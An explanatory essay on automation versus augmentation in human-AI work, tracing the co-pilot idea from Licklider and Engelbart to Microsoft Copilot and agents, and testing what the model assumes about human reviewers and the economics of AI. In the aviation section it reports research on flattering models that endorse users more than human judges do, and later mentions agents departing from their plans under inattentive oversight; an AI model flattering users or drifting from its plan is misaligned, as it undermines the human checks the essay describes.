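# Augmentation and automation in human-AI work, and what the co-pilot model assumes

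## The distinction and the origin of the co-pilot idea

Automation and augmentation are two ways a machine can change human work. In automation, a machine does a task that a person used to do. In augmentation, a machine makes a person's work more productive or valuable, or lets them do new work. Both words are older than today's artificial intelligence (AI), but people now use them mostly about AI systems that read, write, program and advise. The co-pilot model is the best-known form of augmentation with AI. The system proposes or drafts, and a human reviews the proposal, decides, and is responsible for the result. The name comes from a programming tool that GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, introduced in 2021, but the idea dates from about 1960.

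### Tasks and jobs

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine usually takes over some of them and leaves the rest, so one tool can automate and augment at the same time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurance claims examiner spends an hour on each claim: 25 minutes reading the file, 10 minutes comparing it with the policy, 15 minutes resolving doubtful points (often by phoning the claimant) and 10 minutes writing the decision letter. The insurer then buys an AI system that reads the file and drafts the letter. The examiner spends 5 minutes checking its output, so each claim now takes her 30 minutes. The system has automated two tasks, and it has also augmented the examiner, who now handles 16 claims in an eight-hour day instead of 8.

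For her employer, the same tool and division of tasks may halve the number of examiners needed or leave it unchanged, depending on how many claims they examine. If 800 claims arrive each day, the insurer needed 100 examiners before and needs 50 now. If cheaper handling leads it to examine small claims it used to pay unread, and the daily total rises to 1,600, it needs all 100 again.

The words "augmentation" and "automation" therefore combine three questions: who performs the task, who controls the decision, and what happens to demand for the worker. Answering one does not settle the others. An insurer could have examiners read every file themselves but require them to follow a score calculated by software, so people would do the work and the software would determine the outcome. It could also require an examiner to sign off on every payment but give her only thirty seconds per file. She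 would then have nominal control, meaning formal authority over a decision without the information, time, skill or power to change it. The co-pilot model assigns drafting to the machine and the decision to the human, but it does not specify how many humans are employed. Their pay also depends on whether the machine takes over routine or expert tasks, a distinction for which economists have finer categories.

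### Licklider and Engelbart

Around 1960, many programs in the young field of AI aimed to match people at intellectual work. One of them, which Herbert Gelernter ran on an IBM 704, proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar errors. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) cited that program with respect but proposed a different aim, which was for a person and a computer to work through a problem together in real time. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program covered. The computer would do the "routinizable" work between decisions, such as turning a hypothesis into a model, testing the model against data and plotting the result.

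Licklider's evidence for this division was a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, a sample he admitted was inadequate. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, when he compared six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, no two experimenters had used the same measure of speech-to-noise ratio. He calculated for several hours to make the data comparable, and then needed only seconds to see the answer. A machine that automated those calculations would have augmented the scientist.

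Licklider also described a kind of human-machine work he did not want. In some large computer-centred systems, operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" because they had started as attempts at full automation and fallen short, and he wrote that the people who remained were "there more to help than to be helped". A claims examiner who spends the day typing in whatever the software failed to read has this kind of job, despite working alongside an AI system.

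Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. From this he inferred that there would be about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Part of his division of labour is now out of date. He gave computers a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis, pattern-matching and recognising what is relevant, all of which are now ordinary uses of AI. Any case for augmentation that depends on a fixed list of human strengths could become outdated in the same way.

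The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, turned the idea into a research programme. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as he needs to, and derive solutions. The gains he had in mind included speed, better understanding, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He gave the example of an architect working at a screen with a computer that Engelbart called a "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation and enters the walls and floors. The computer redraws the site from any angle, looks up catalogue data, and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road early on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window.

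Engelbart also saw every process as made up of smaller ones, which he sorted into those a person carries out alone, those an artifact carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. For a short memo, a person might do the first three in their head and use tools for the last two. Engelbart called the ability to select, order and supervise these steps the executive capability. In his scheme, automating single steps is thus a normal part of augmentation, and the person keeps the executive part.

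Engelbart also argued in his report that improving one small step can change the whole way a person works. His example was an imagined typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, which would let a writer put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterwards. He counted training among the means of augmentation, along with tools, language and methods, so giving someone a machine was only part of augmenting their work. For a first prototype, he recommended a system to make people more effective at computer programming, the field where the modern co-pilot began 59 years later.

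### Levels of automation

Control-system engineers needed a way to describe arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a scale of ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version in 2000. It is given below, slightly shortened.

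| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
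| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the human |

The co-pilot model covers levels 2 to 5. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, places decision-support tools for air traffic controllers in the same range. A programming assistant that shows one possible completion works at level 4, and an email assistant that sends its draft when the user clicks works at level 5. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for control, because from that point the machine goes ahead even if the human does nothing.

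Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a single number is too coarse for most systems. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out) and noted that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The claims system described earlier is highly automated in the first two stages, since it reads the file and extracts the facts, but much less so in the third, where the examiner decides. Although she has authority over the payment, she relies on what the system extracted, so if it missed a document, she will decide without it unless she opens the file herself.

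The scale has limits as a guide to augmentation. It has one dimension, so more automation always appears as less human control. Engelbart's architect does not fit this pattern, because he can control more of the building when his clerk does more of the calculating. The scale also assigns level 5 both to an examiner who studies each file and to one who approves everything unread. In 2000, Sheridan remarked with some concern that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

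### How "copilot" became a product name

In a 2023 talk written up by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, GitHub's Mario Rodriguez traced one catalyst for GitHub Copilot to an internal paper from August 2020, "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?" When the product appeared, GitHub presented it as a partner rather than an automated programmer. *Introducing GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2021) called it an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or entire functions as the user typed. It ran on OpenAI's Codex model.

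In pair programming, two developers write code together. The driver writes the code, and the navigator directs the work and reviews it. *Taking Flight with Copilot*, a study of the tool's earliest users by Bird, Ford and colleagues, gives the developer the navigator's role. The pair-programming metaphor therefore makes the tool the driver, whereas the copilot metaphor makes it an assistant to the person at the controls. Bird and colleagues watched five professional Python developers use the tool for the first time, to build a tic-tac-toe game and a feature for sending email. Even with this first, simplest version of the product, they saw early signs that developers using it often spend more time reading and reviewing code than writing it. The sample was small, but they noted that other investigations supported the finding.

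Microsoft extended the name to office work in March 2023. *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Microsoft, 2023) promised users of Word, Excel and Outlook that "you're always in control" and that they would decide what to keep, modify or discard. It acknowledged that the drafts would sometimes be only "usefully wrong". Two months later, at its developers' conference, Microsoft began using "a copilot" to mean any application that uses modern AI to assist a person with a complex cognitive task. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, expected outside developers to build most of them. The same announcement described copilots that would act as well as suggest. Plugins would let them take actions for the user, such as arranging a salesperson's trip within company travel policy, and "orchestration" would let the software break a large task into steps and carry them out.

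The word spread quickly after that. Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a blog history of the term, says that Microsoft soon had about a dozen products with the name. It also reports that in June 2026, the Merriam-Webster dictionary's first three usage examples for the aviation sense of "copilot" came from writing about AI. The dictionary still defined a copilot as a qualified pilot who assists or relieves the pilot "but is not in command".

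The early tools matched only half of that definition. Microsoft has explained that a co-pilot in aviation is a second trained professional who can take over if the main pilot is unable to continue. A program that completes lines of code cannot do that. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz included this backup role but put subordination first. The pilot makes the critical decisions, bears ultimate responsibility, and assigns and withdraws the co-pilot's tasks. Others disliked the metaphor altogether, including the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who had objected to it in the 1990s. Making Science Public suggests that the ambiguity is commercially useful because a company can use one name to sell autonomy to investors and subordination to users and regulators. This is an inference from marketing language, and confirming it would require evidence about what buyers and regulators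 believed.

### From suggestions to assigned work

In current AI usage, an agent is a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little human input between steps. In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, Wang and Lu (2025) compare the user's role when working with an agent and with two earlier kinds of AI tool, the chatbot and the copilot. With a chatbot, the user asks, reads the reply and keeps track of the task. With a copilot, the user works inside a program such as a text editor, receives suggestions about the open document, and moves results between programs. With an agent, the user states a goal, and the software divides it into subtasks and executes them. Wang and Lu found the agents of 2025 hard to supervise because users rarely saw the reasons for a decision and could not revise steps midway.

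By 2026 Microsoft's Copilot had moved in this direction. Udinmwen (2026), in *Microsoft just gave Copilot a serious upgrade*, described the September overhaul as a change from an assistant into a persistent workplace agent. According to The News International's *Microsoft overhauls Copilot with natural-language coding and autonomous AI agents* (2026), the new agents keep working on delegated tasks while the user is offline or busy. The main tab puts this delegated work beside the chat window and the office programs. The Copilot features that Spataro (2026) presented in November, in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, include one called Autopilot. Two years earlier, the researcher Advait Sarkar had used that word in a paper called "When Copilot Becomes Autopilot" to warn about people sliding into ceding control to AI.

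In Engelbart's terms, the agent has taken over much of the executive capability. The person still chooses the goal and judges the product, but the software now selects and orders most of the steps. This makes the arrangement hard to place on the ten-level scale. Suppose the claims examiner assigns an agent sixteen files in the evening and finds sixteen drafted decisions in the morning. No payment goes out until she approves it, so for payments the system works at level 5, as before. But the agent chose which documents to consult and which inconsistencies to pursue or drop at level 7 or 8, reporting those choices afterwards or only on request. A programmer who accepted a suggested line in 2021 had usually just typed the lines above it and knew what the next one was for. The examiner has to work out the reasons for each decision from the agent's draft, or read the file herself.

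## What the co-pilot model assumes about the human

An examiner who reviews an agent's drafted decisions improves on the agent's work only if she meets certain conditions. For example, she must have knowledge the agent lacks and be able to spot a bad draft without redoing the work. The co-pilot model assumes these conditions hold, but researchers can test whether they do. The table below lists six of them, each with a finding that would show that it does not hold in a particular job.

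| Condition | What the model assumes | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The human knows relevant things that the system does not | Among cases that look identical to the system, the human's judgements fit the outcomes no better than chance |
| Checking | The human can tell good output from bad with less effort than producing it | Reviewers miss errors that researchers plant in the output, or catch them only by redoing the work |
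| Independence | The human forms a view that the machine has not already shaped | People who see the machine's wrong answers first repeat them more often than people who write down their own answer first |
| Power | The human has the time, authority and incentive to intervene | Reviews take less time than reading the material would, or people who overrule the system suffer for it |
| Skill | The human keeps the ability to do the work | Unaided performance falls after months of using the system, or newcomers never reach the old standard |
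| Joint result | Human and system together do better | Either one alone does as well as the pair |

Researchers call the joint-result condition complementarity, which means that the human and AI together do better than either does alone. People can easily mistake an improvement over the human alone for complementarity. Suppose an examiner decides 80 per cent of claims correctly on her own, the system alone decides 90 per cent correctly, and the two together decide 85 per cent correctly. The system has made her more accurate, but the insurer would get more claims right by using the system alone.

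The other five conditions are reasons to expect complementarity, but none guarantees it, and not all are strictly necessary. For example, someone with no extra information may still weigh the same facts better than the current system does, although a better system could remove that advantage.

### Broken legs

The classic example of human context comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. A formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now reject the formula's prediction, because the injury is easy to confirm and almost certain to keep him at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare.

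Meehl did not mean this as a general defence of intuition. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a count of 136 studies comparing experts' judgement with statistical prediction. At most 5 per cent favoured the experts.

Experts who know about broken legs can still predict less accurately than the formula if they overrule it too often. Suppose, with invented figures, that the formula predicts a cinema visit for each of 100 professors, and 90 of them go. One of the ten who stay at home has a broken leg. A person who overrules the formula only for him gets 91 right. Another person also overrules it for nine others because they looked tired or mentioned a deadline. If those hunches are no better than chance, about eight of the nine will be wrong, and the total falls to about 84. The context condition therefore requires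 the human both to have extra facts and to recognise which of them matter.

An expert may have useful facts that a formula lacks and still make more mistakes than the formula, so comparing their accuracy cannot show whether she has such facts. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for whether an expert uses information beyond the recorded inputs. They pair past cases whose recorded inputs are nearly the same, swap the expert's two judgements in a random selection of the pairs, and repeat this many times. If the expert relied only on the recorded inputs, the swaps should make little difference to how well the judgements fit the outcomes. If the real judgements fit better than almost all the swapped versions, the expert was probably using other information.

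They applied the test to a hospital emergency department, where physicians decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The physicians passed, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than they were. A hospital that replaced them with the score for its accuracy would have lost information. But passing does not show how to combine the physicians' information with the score, and the result holds only for the score's nine inputs. A system that also used the nurses' notes might capture what the physicians had noticed.

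Extra information is also useless to a decision it cannot change. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, showed this for cases where a person adds evidence to a model's estimate. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 20 per cent and a radiologist's reading raises it to 60. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, doctors should treat whenever the chance exceeds 50 per cent, so the reading changes the decision. If a missed case is five times as bad, they should treat above about 17 per cent, which the model's estimate already exceeds. If a false alarm is five times as bad, the threshold is about 83 per cent, so they should not treat even after the reading.

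Shah and colleagues then used five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. They looked at the tenth of cases where a radiologist disagreed most with the model, where a hospital might expect human review to matter most. When missed cases and false alarms were weighted equally, the reading had no value for the decision in 11 per cent of these cases. The share was 28 per cent when missed cases were weighted more heavily, and 97 per cent when false alarms were. The researchers chose these weights and allowed only two actions. If a hospital could also order a second scan, a radiologist's doubts could change more decisions. Still, the same expert with the same knowledge can be valuable in one clinic and redundant in another if the clinics weigh errors differently.

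### When the system can read the records

Knowing about the professor's broken leg gives the human an advantage only until the system has that information too. If the professor emails his department about the plaster cast, software that reads his email can correct the forecast itself.

Office AI increasingly has this kind of access. Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* describes a service, generally available since June 2026, that continuously processes a company's email, calendars, meetings, chats and files so that agents can draw on them. Microsoft says it also helps Copilot learn what skills people have, which projects are important, and who works with and for whom. This information covers much of what an experienced employee knows about an office.

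*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can take over a whole position. The agent starts with no memory of the organisation. It receives the previous holder's mailbox, files and message threads, and a handbook explaining the systems and who has authority over whom. It is told that the records are not its own memories and that the previous holder may well have been a person. It may also ask colleagues questions. A new human employee would start with much the same materials, so if an agent used them well, a human supervisor would have much less context that the agent lacked.

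There is an economic argument that this should change who decides. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that decisions belong with the person on the spot, because knowledge of local circumstances cannot travel to a central planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reconsider this with a model of a firm, such as a café chain. While only the local manager can hold the knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes, it pays to let her own the café, because ownership gives her more reason to learn. Once AI turns that knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, the balance can tip towards central control. In the model, central ownership is certain to be better when

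λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction of the cafés multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the return that she could get without headquarters. If she could get a fifth of it alone, central ownership is sure to win once joint direction multiplies the return by more than 1.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have in mind AI that can do all the cognitive work people can, so this is a claim about where things are heading more than about any present firm.

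Some relevant information is not in the records, and some tasks are difficult for reasons other than missing information. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes the technical difficulty of a task from the difficulty that comes from its place in an organisation. In one example, a human resources employee has to determine a group of employees' service date after a merger. The arithmetic is trivial once she knows which date counts, but she may first have to find out who is entitled to decide that. The paper argues that better technical capabilities do not necessarily solve such problems, and that few benchmarks measure them.

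The claims examiner's phone calls show how the human's advantage in context can shrink. Today, only she hears a claimant hesitate over when the pipe burst. If the insurer starts recording and transcribing calls, the system will have the claimant's words too, and perhaps the hesitation. She would still be the only one who could ask the next question, until the insurer lets an AI agent make calls. An employer that relies on the human having context the system lacks needs to check that this is still true each time the system gains a new source of data.

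### Aviation's lessons

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, by the Microsoft researchers Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, defends the co-pilot metaphor because it leaves the human in command and points designers towards aviation's lessons about automation. Many of those lessons are discouraging. In a classic study, even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Early autopilots led some pilots to accept whatever the machine did, or to act only when it alerted them, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Taking over in an emergency is hard for someone who has not been following events. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on a 747's autopilot during an engine failure, became disoriented, and fell 30,000 feet before recovering. Skills also fade without use, a problem Lisanne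 Bainbridge described in 1983.

Aviation addresses these problems through training. Airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft and return regularly to a simulator, where instructors introduce faults so that crews practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. Offices have no standard equivalent. An insurer could add faulty drafts to an examiner's queue to see whether she catches them, which would also test the checking condition, but buying a co-pilot product does not oblige the insurer to do this.

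Pilots use checklists to make monitoring specific. Before take-off, one pilot reads out each item and the other confirms it. Someone reviewing a drafted report usually has no such list, so how closely they check it depends on how much energy they have. Pilots also stay in practice at both flying and monitoring because the captain and first officer may swap roles from one flight to the next. When an office AI drafts every document, the human is always the one monitoring.

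Crews also had to learn to disagree, and airlines now train them to speak up. Junior crew members' reluctance to challenge the KLM captain contributed to the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history. AI systems can fail in the same way as a deferential first officer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which flattering models endorsed users more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted those models more.

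The co-pilot model also assumes that the human and the software both bear the consequences of a mistake. Two pilots are on the same aircraft, so they have the same overwhelming reason to get it right. A bad claims decision harms the claimant but has no consequences for the software. The examiner's incentive to decide correctly depends on whether her employer counts her errors or only her claims per day.

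An employer willing to pay for the time could meet the power condition more easily in an office than an airline can in a cockpit. A pilot may have only seconds to respond, while an examiner can put a file aside, phone the claimant and decide the next day, and she can often reverse a mistake.

Sellen and Horvitz accept that machines may be more accurate at prediction and diagnosis, and they do not claim that human command always gives better results. They want a human in charge partly so that someone is accountable and considers what a recommendation would mean in the open world. Their argument still holds if the joint-result condition fails, but not if the power condition fails, because holding someone responsible for a decision she had no time to examine achieves little.

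### Instruments instead of co-pilots

Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, thought designers should not build a co-pilot at all. In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Weiser (1992) criticized the "interface agent", a program that would act like a well-trained butler, learn its user's habits and offer help. He objected that such a program "has no human context for needs". He also described two ways to help a pilot avoid a collision. In the first, a computer co-pilot watches the situation and calls out "collision, collision, go right and down". In the second, the cockpit continuously displays the surrounding airspace in the background, so that the pilot would no more fly into another aircraft than walk into a wall.

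The difference is directly relevant to the checking and independence conditions. The pilot who hears the warning has the machine's conclusion and a few seconds to decide whether to obey it, while the pilot with the display has formed a view of the airspace before any danger arises. In a later article, *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) compared good tools to eyeglasses, which people look through rather than at. He added that even two people need time and attention to work smoothly together, so a computer modelled on a colleague would take attention away from the task.

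Airliners eventually got a collision-avoidance system that both shows nearby traffic on a display and, when a collision is close, orders the crew to climb or descend. The order can be better than anything the pilot could work out from the display, because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the system's order to climb, and the aircraft collided. In that case, the machine had context that the humans lacked. Weiser conceded that agents were the better model for some purposes, such as filtering information and controlling who could interrupt him.

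In *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (2025), Geoffrey Litt revived the argument for current AI. A HUD, or head-up display, projects flight information such as the horizon and altitude onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. Litt's everyday example is the spellchecker, which underlines misspelt words without the user having to converse with it. In programming, the co-pilot approach to a bug is to ask an agent to fix it. Litt has sometimes had more success asking AI to build a custom debugger, a tool that shows what the program is doing as it runs. He can then find the bug himself, and he notices other problems along the way.

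Litt thinks delegation is sometimes better than a display. He would delegate routine, predictable work, as pilots hand straight and level flight to the autopilot. In an emergency, such as landing in the Hudson River after hitting a flock of birds, the pilot takes manual control and needs excellent instruments. Litt offers this as an intuition drawn from the analogy and his own programming. A worker who delegates everything routine gets little practice for the emergency, so Litt's division of labour depends on the skill condition. It also depends on someone recognising when the work has stopped being routine.

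Displays have drawbacks too. While the examiner reads the file, a version of the claims system built on Litt's principle might highlight a date that conflicts with the policy. She would understand the claim and form her own view of it, but she would still spend most of the original 25 minutes reading, and her employer bought the system to save that time. Displays can also mislead. A spellchecker does not underline "form" where the writer meant "from", so a writer who looks only for underlining will miss the error.

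### From co-pilot to autopilot

Litt wants people to choose when to delegate, but Advait Sarkar worries that they will do so without thinking about it. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), Sarkar, Xu and colleagues argue that AI poses a more serious and lasting risk in office tasks with no single right answer than it does through factual errors, which developers know how to reduce. An accurate summary of a document, for example, may still leave out what mattered or strike the wrong tone for its readers. People tend to stop at the first acceptable answer, and AI supplies one in seconds, so users gradually stop making decisions that are still theirs to make.

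If this is right, better systems make the checking condition harder to meet. If one draft in 20 is wrong, the examiner who handles 16 claims a day can expect about four errors a week, which is enough to keep her looking. If the system improves to one in 500, she can expect one error about every six weeks, after roughly 42 hours of checking at five minutes a draft. By then she will probably have stopped paying attention. The better system may still produce fewer wrong decisions overall even if she catches none of its errors, but in that case her checking contributes nothing to the improvement.

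Omissions are especially hard to check. The examiner can confirm a fact in the draft by turning to the page it came from, but to confirm that the draft has left out nothing important, she has to read the file, which is the work the system was supposed to save. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes this as an old trade-off in automation, in which overseers either trust the machine too much or end up doing everything themselves. It adds that oversight takes expert judgement, so the job usually goes to experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures.

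Agents make the trade-off worse because there is more to check. Mitchell and colleagues describe users approving one prompt after another to keep an agent running, until they stop paying attention to what they approve. They cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a case. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", which, if true, would mean that the co-pilot arrangement slowly erodes the human skill it depends on. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the evidence on deferral and skill is more varied than this conclusion suggests.

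Sarkar and colleagues proposed that AI should sometimes argue with its user. Their prototype helps users choose a shortlist from a spreadsheet. The AI suggests criteria and sorts the rows, then generates "provocations", short criticisms of its own criteria that point out risks, biases and alternatives. In a later user study, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found that provocations could induce critical thinking, including thinking about one's own reasoning. Users' experience of them depended on factors including the urgency of the task, the user's expertise, and whether the user could act on the criticism. However, the AI still selects the criticisms, so they may not reveal a problem it has missed altogether.

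*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. This fits the worry, but a survey cannot show which causes which. Microsoft Research, where Sarkar works, describes the wider findings as mixed, with some studies showing that AI improves creativity and critical thinking when people use it in the right way, and others showing the opposite. It also quotes Sarkar, who fears that office workers will end up in the job of "professional validator of robots' opinions".

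### Is it collaboration?

In *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, Sarkar (2023) also objects to the word "collaboration", which people often use for work with a co-pilot. He accepts that they mean well, because they want to describe a future in which AI supports people instead of replacing them. But nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer, and he thinks AI is also a tool.

Part of his case is out of date. He argued that AI trained only on text could not connect words with the things they refer to, but he expected broader training to change this, and developers now routinely train models on images and sound as well. The comparison with a hammer also fits an agent poorly, since a hammer does not choose which nail to hit. The choice of words still affects who takes the blame. Making Science Public reports on experiments by Petersen and Almore, who found that when a text described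 AI systems as agents, readers held the companies that made the systems less responsible for the systems' mistakes.

The more durable part of Sarkar's argument is about the people the word leaves out. The maker and the user of an ordinary tool, such as a camera, share the credit. AI usually involves a third group, the workers who label the examples a system learns from. Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling the harmful text used to train ChatGPT's filters. In Sarkar's view, people who seem to be collaborating with a machine are really collaborating at a distance with these workers, who go unnamed and receive little of the pay.

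The machine may already have some of the judgement that the human is supposed to add, because some experts, including radiologists, farmers and teachers, label data for systems meant to automate part of their own work. A radiologist who checks such a system's reading may be comparing her judgement with that of other radiologists, which the developers paid for once and can now copy at almost no cost.

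## Economic theory: when AI makes expertise more or less valuable

Economists have several theories of when a machine makes a person's expertise more valuable and when it makes it less valuable. For example, if developers build a system that copies a radiologist's judgement, hospitals may become less willing to pay her to read scans, even if she reads them as well as ever. Economists largely agree on how these effects work, but they disagree about whether firms and developers favour automation too much and whether automation and augmentation are separate things.

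### The task-based model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models production as a set of tasks, each of which firms give either to labour or to capital, which includes software as well as machines. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. Many other economic models treat new technology as something that makes workers or machines uniformly better at whatever they already do.

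In the model, tasks lie on a line of fixed length, ordered by how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines can do every task up to a point, I, and only people can do the tasks from I to the end of the line, N. Automation moves I up, so machines can do more of the tasks. Inventing new tasks that need people moves N up, and the oldest tasks drop off the other end. In the simplest version, the share of an industry's income that goes to workers is N − I.

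The effect on workers then follows from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labour's share

The wage bill is everything employers pay for labour, so it reflects both the number of jobs and how much they pay. It equals an industry's value added (what it produces minus what it buys from other industries) multiplied by labour's share of that value. The displacement effect of automation lowers labour's share, because machines now do tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises value added, because the machines are cheaper, and that increases demand for people in the tasks that remain. If automation cuts labour's share by a tenth, from 60 to 54 per cent, the wage bill falls unless value added grows by more than 11 per cent.

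A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. Software that costs slightly less than clerks displaces as many of them as software that costs far less, but it adds little to output. For this reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo rejected the common belief that "brilliant" automation is the main threat to labour.

New tasks have what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a reinstatement effect, which raises both labour's share and the wage bill. Computers, for instance, replaced some office work but also created jobs in programming, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slow growth of the US wage bill in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weak productivity growth. They could not observe the tasks directly, so they inferred them from changes in industries' labour shares that prices could not explain, and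 checked the results against other measures of automation and new work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed in their model that people have the advantage in new tasks. They acknowledged that some new tasks suit machines better, but set those aside. The assumption matters more for AI than it did for looms or robots, because if an AI agent can learn a new kind of work as soon as it appears, inventing new tasks will not reliably create work for people.

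Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the wage rises when the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect, even though a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, however, the displacement effect is larger and the wage falls.

The effect on employment also depends on timing, because an established firm can cut hours as soon as a tool works, while a new product has to find customers before anyone hires staff for it. Esposito and Zhang (2026) simulated this delay in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. A sudden jump in AI's efficiency cut hired hours by 4.6 per cent at once, but hours fell by only a quarter of a per cent when the same gain arrived over seven years. They also studied the spread of computing and found that by 1998, firms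 started in 1978 or later provided 42 per cent of US payroll jobs. Statistics that record lost jobs sooner than new ones will overstate displacement for years.

### How demand decides

Some tools make a person faster without taking over any task. An electrician who swaps her hand tool for an electric cable stripper still does the wiring herself.

In an invented example, a city has 100 electricians who each install 10 sockets a day and earn $400 a day, so the labour for each socket costs $40. A new tool lets each of them install 12.5 sockets a day. If daily pay stays the same, the tool costs next to nothing and competition passes the saving on to customers, the price of labour per socket falls to $32. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

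| Situation | Sockets sold per day | Electricians needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 100 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 1,118 | 89 |
| After, elasticity 1 | 1,250 | 100 |
| After, elasticity 2 | 1,563 | 125 |

Output per worker rises by 25 per cent in all three cases, yet employment falls, stays the same or grows. If the elasticity is constant, the rule is:

new employment = old employment × g^(e − 1)

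where g is the factor by which output per worker grows (here 1.25) and e is the elasticity.

Pay can change instead of employment. If nobody can enter or leave the trade quickly, the same 100 electricians install 1,250 sockets a day, and the price must fall until customers buy that many. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to $25.60 and an electrician's daily earnings fall from $400 to $320. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls only to about $35.80 and daily earnings rise to about $447.

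Brynjolfsson (2022) recounts in *The Turing Trap* that jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and demand for air travel grew so much that airlines needed more pilots. He adds that past performance does not guarantee future results. The effect on jobs depends on how customers respond, so nobody can predict it by studying the tool alone. Demand for insurance claims processing may be less elastic than demand for air travel, since cheaper processing does not cause more burst pipes.

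### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's larger argument is that building machines to imitate people could leave most people with less bargaining power and dependent on whoever controls the machines. He thinks the ambition to imitate people has shaped AI since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation.

Most economically useful knowledge, he notes, used to exist only in people's heads. Employers could not buy it outright, so people with indispensable knowledge could insist on good pay and some say in decisions. They lose this leverage once a machine holds that knowledge, as in the café-chain model he later built with Hitzig. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but recipients would have little power to keep their share. The trap is that people without power have no way to improve their position.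 He thinks augmentation avoids it because people remain indispensable.

He also argues that technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers have too much incentive to automate. For a professor, copying a human ability makes a convenient student project, because people have already shown that the task is possible. For a manager, replacing one step with a machine is easier to test than redesigning the whole process, and labour is usually the largest cost. When people lose work, the harm to their community does not appear in the company's accounts. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) adds that economists have paid little attention to benchmarks, leaderboards and publication norms, which also influence what AI researchers try to build.

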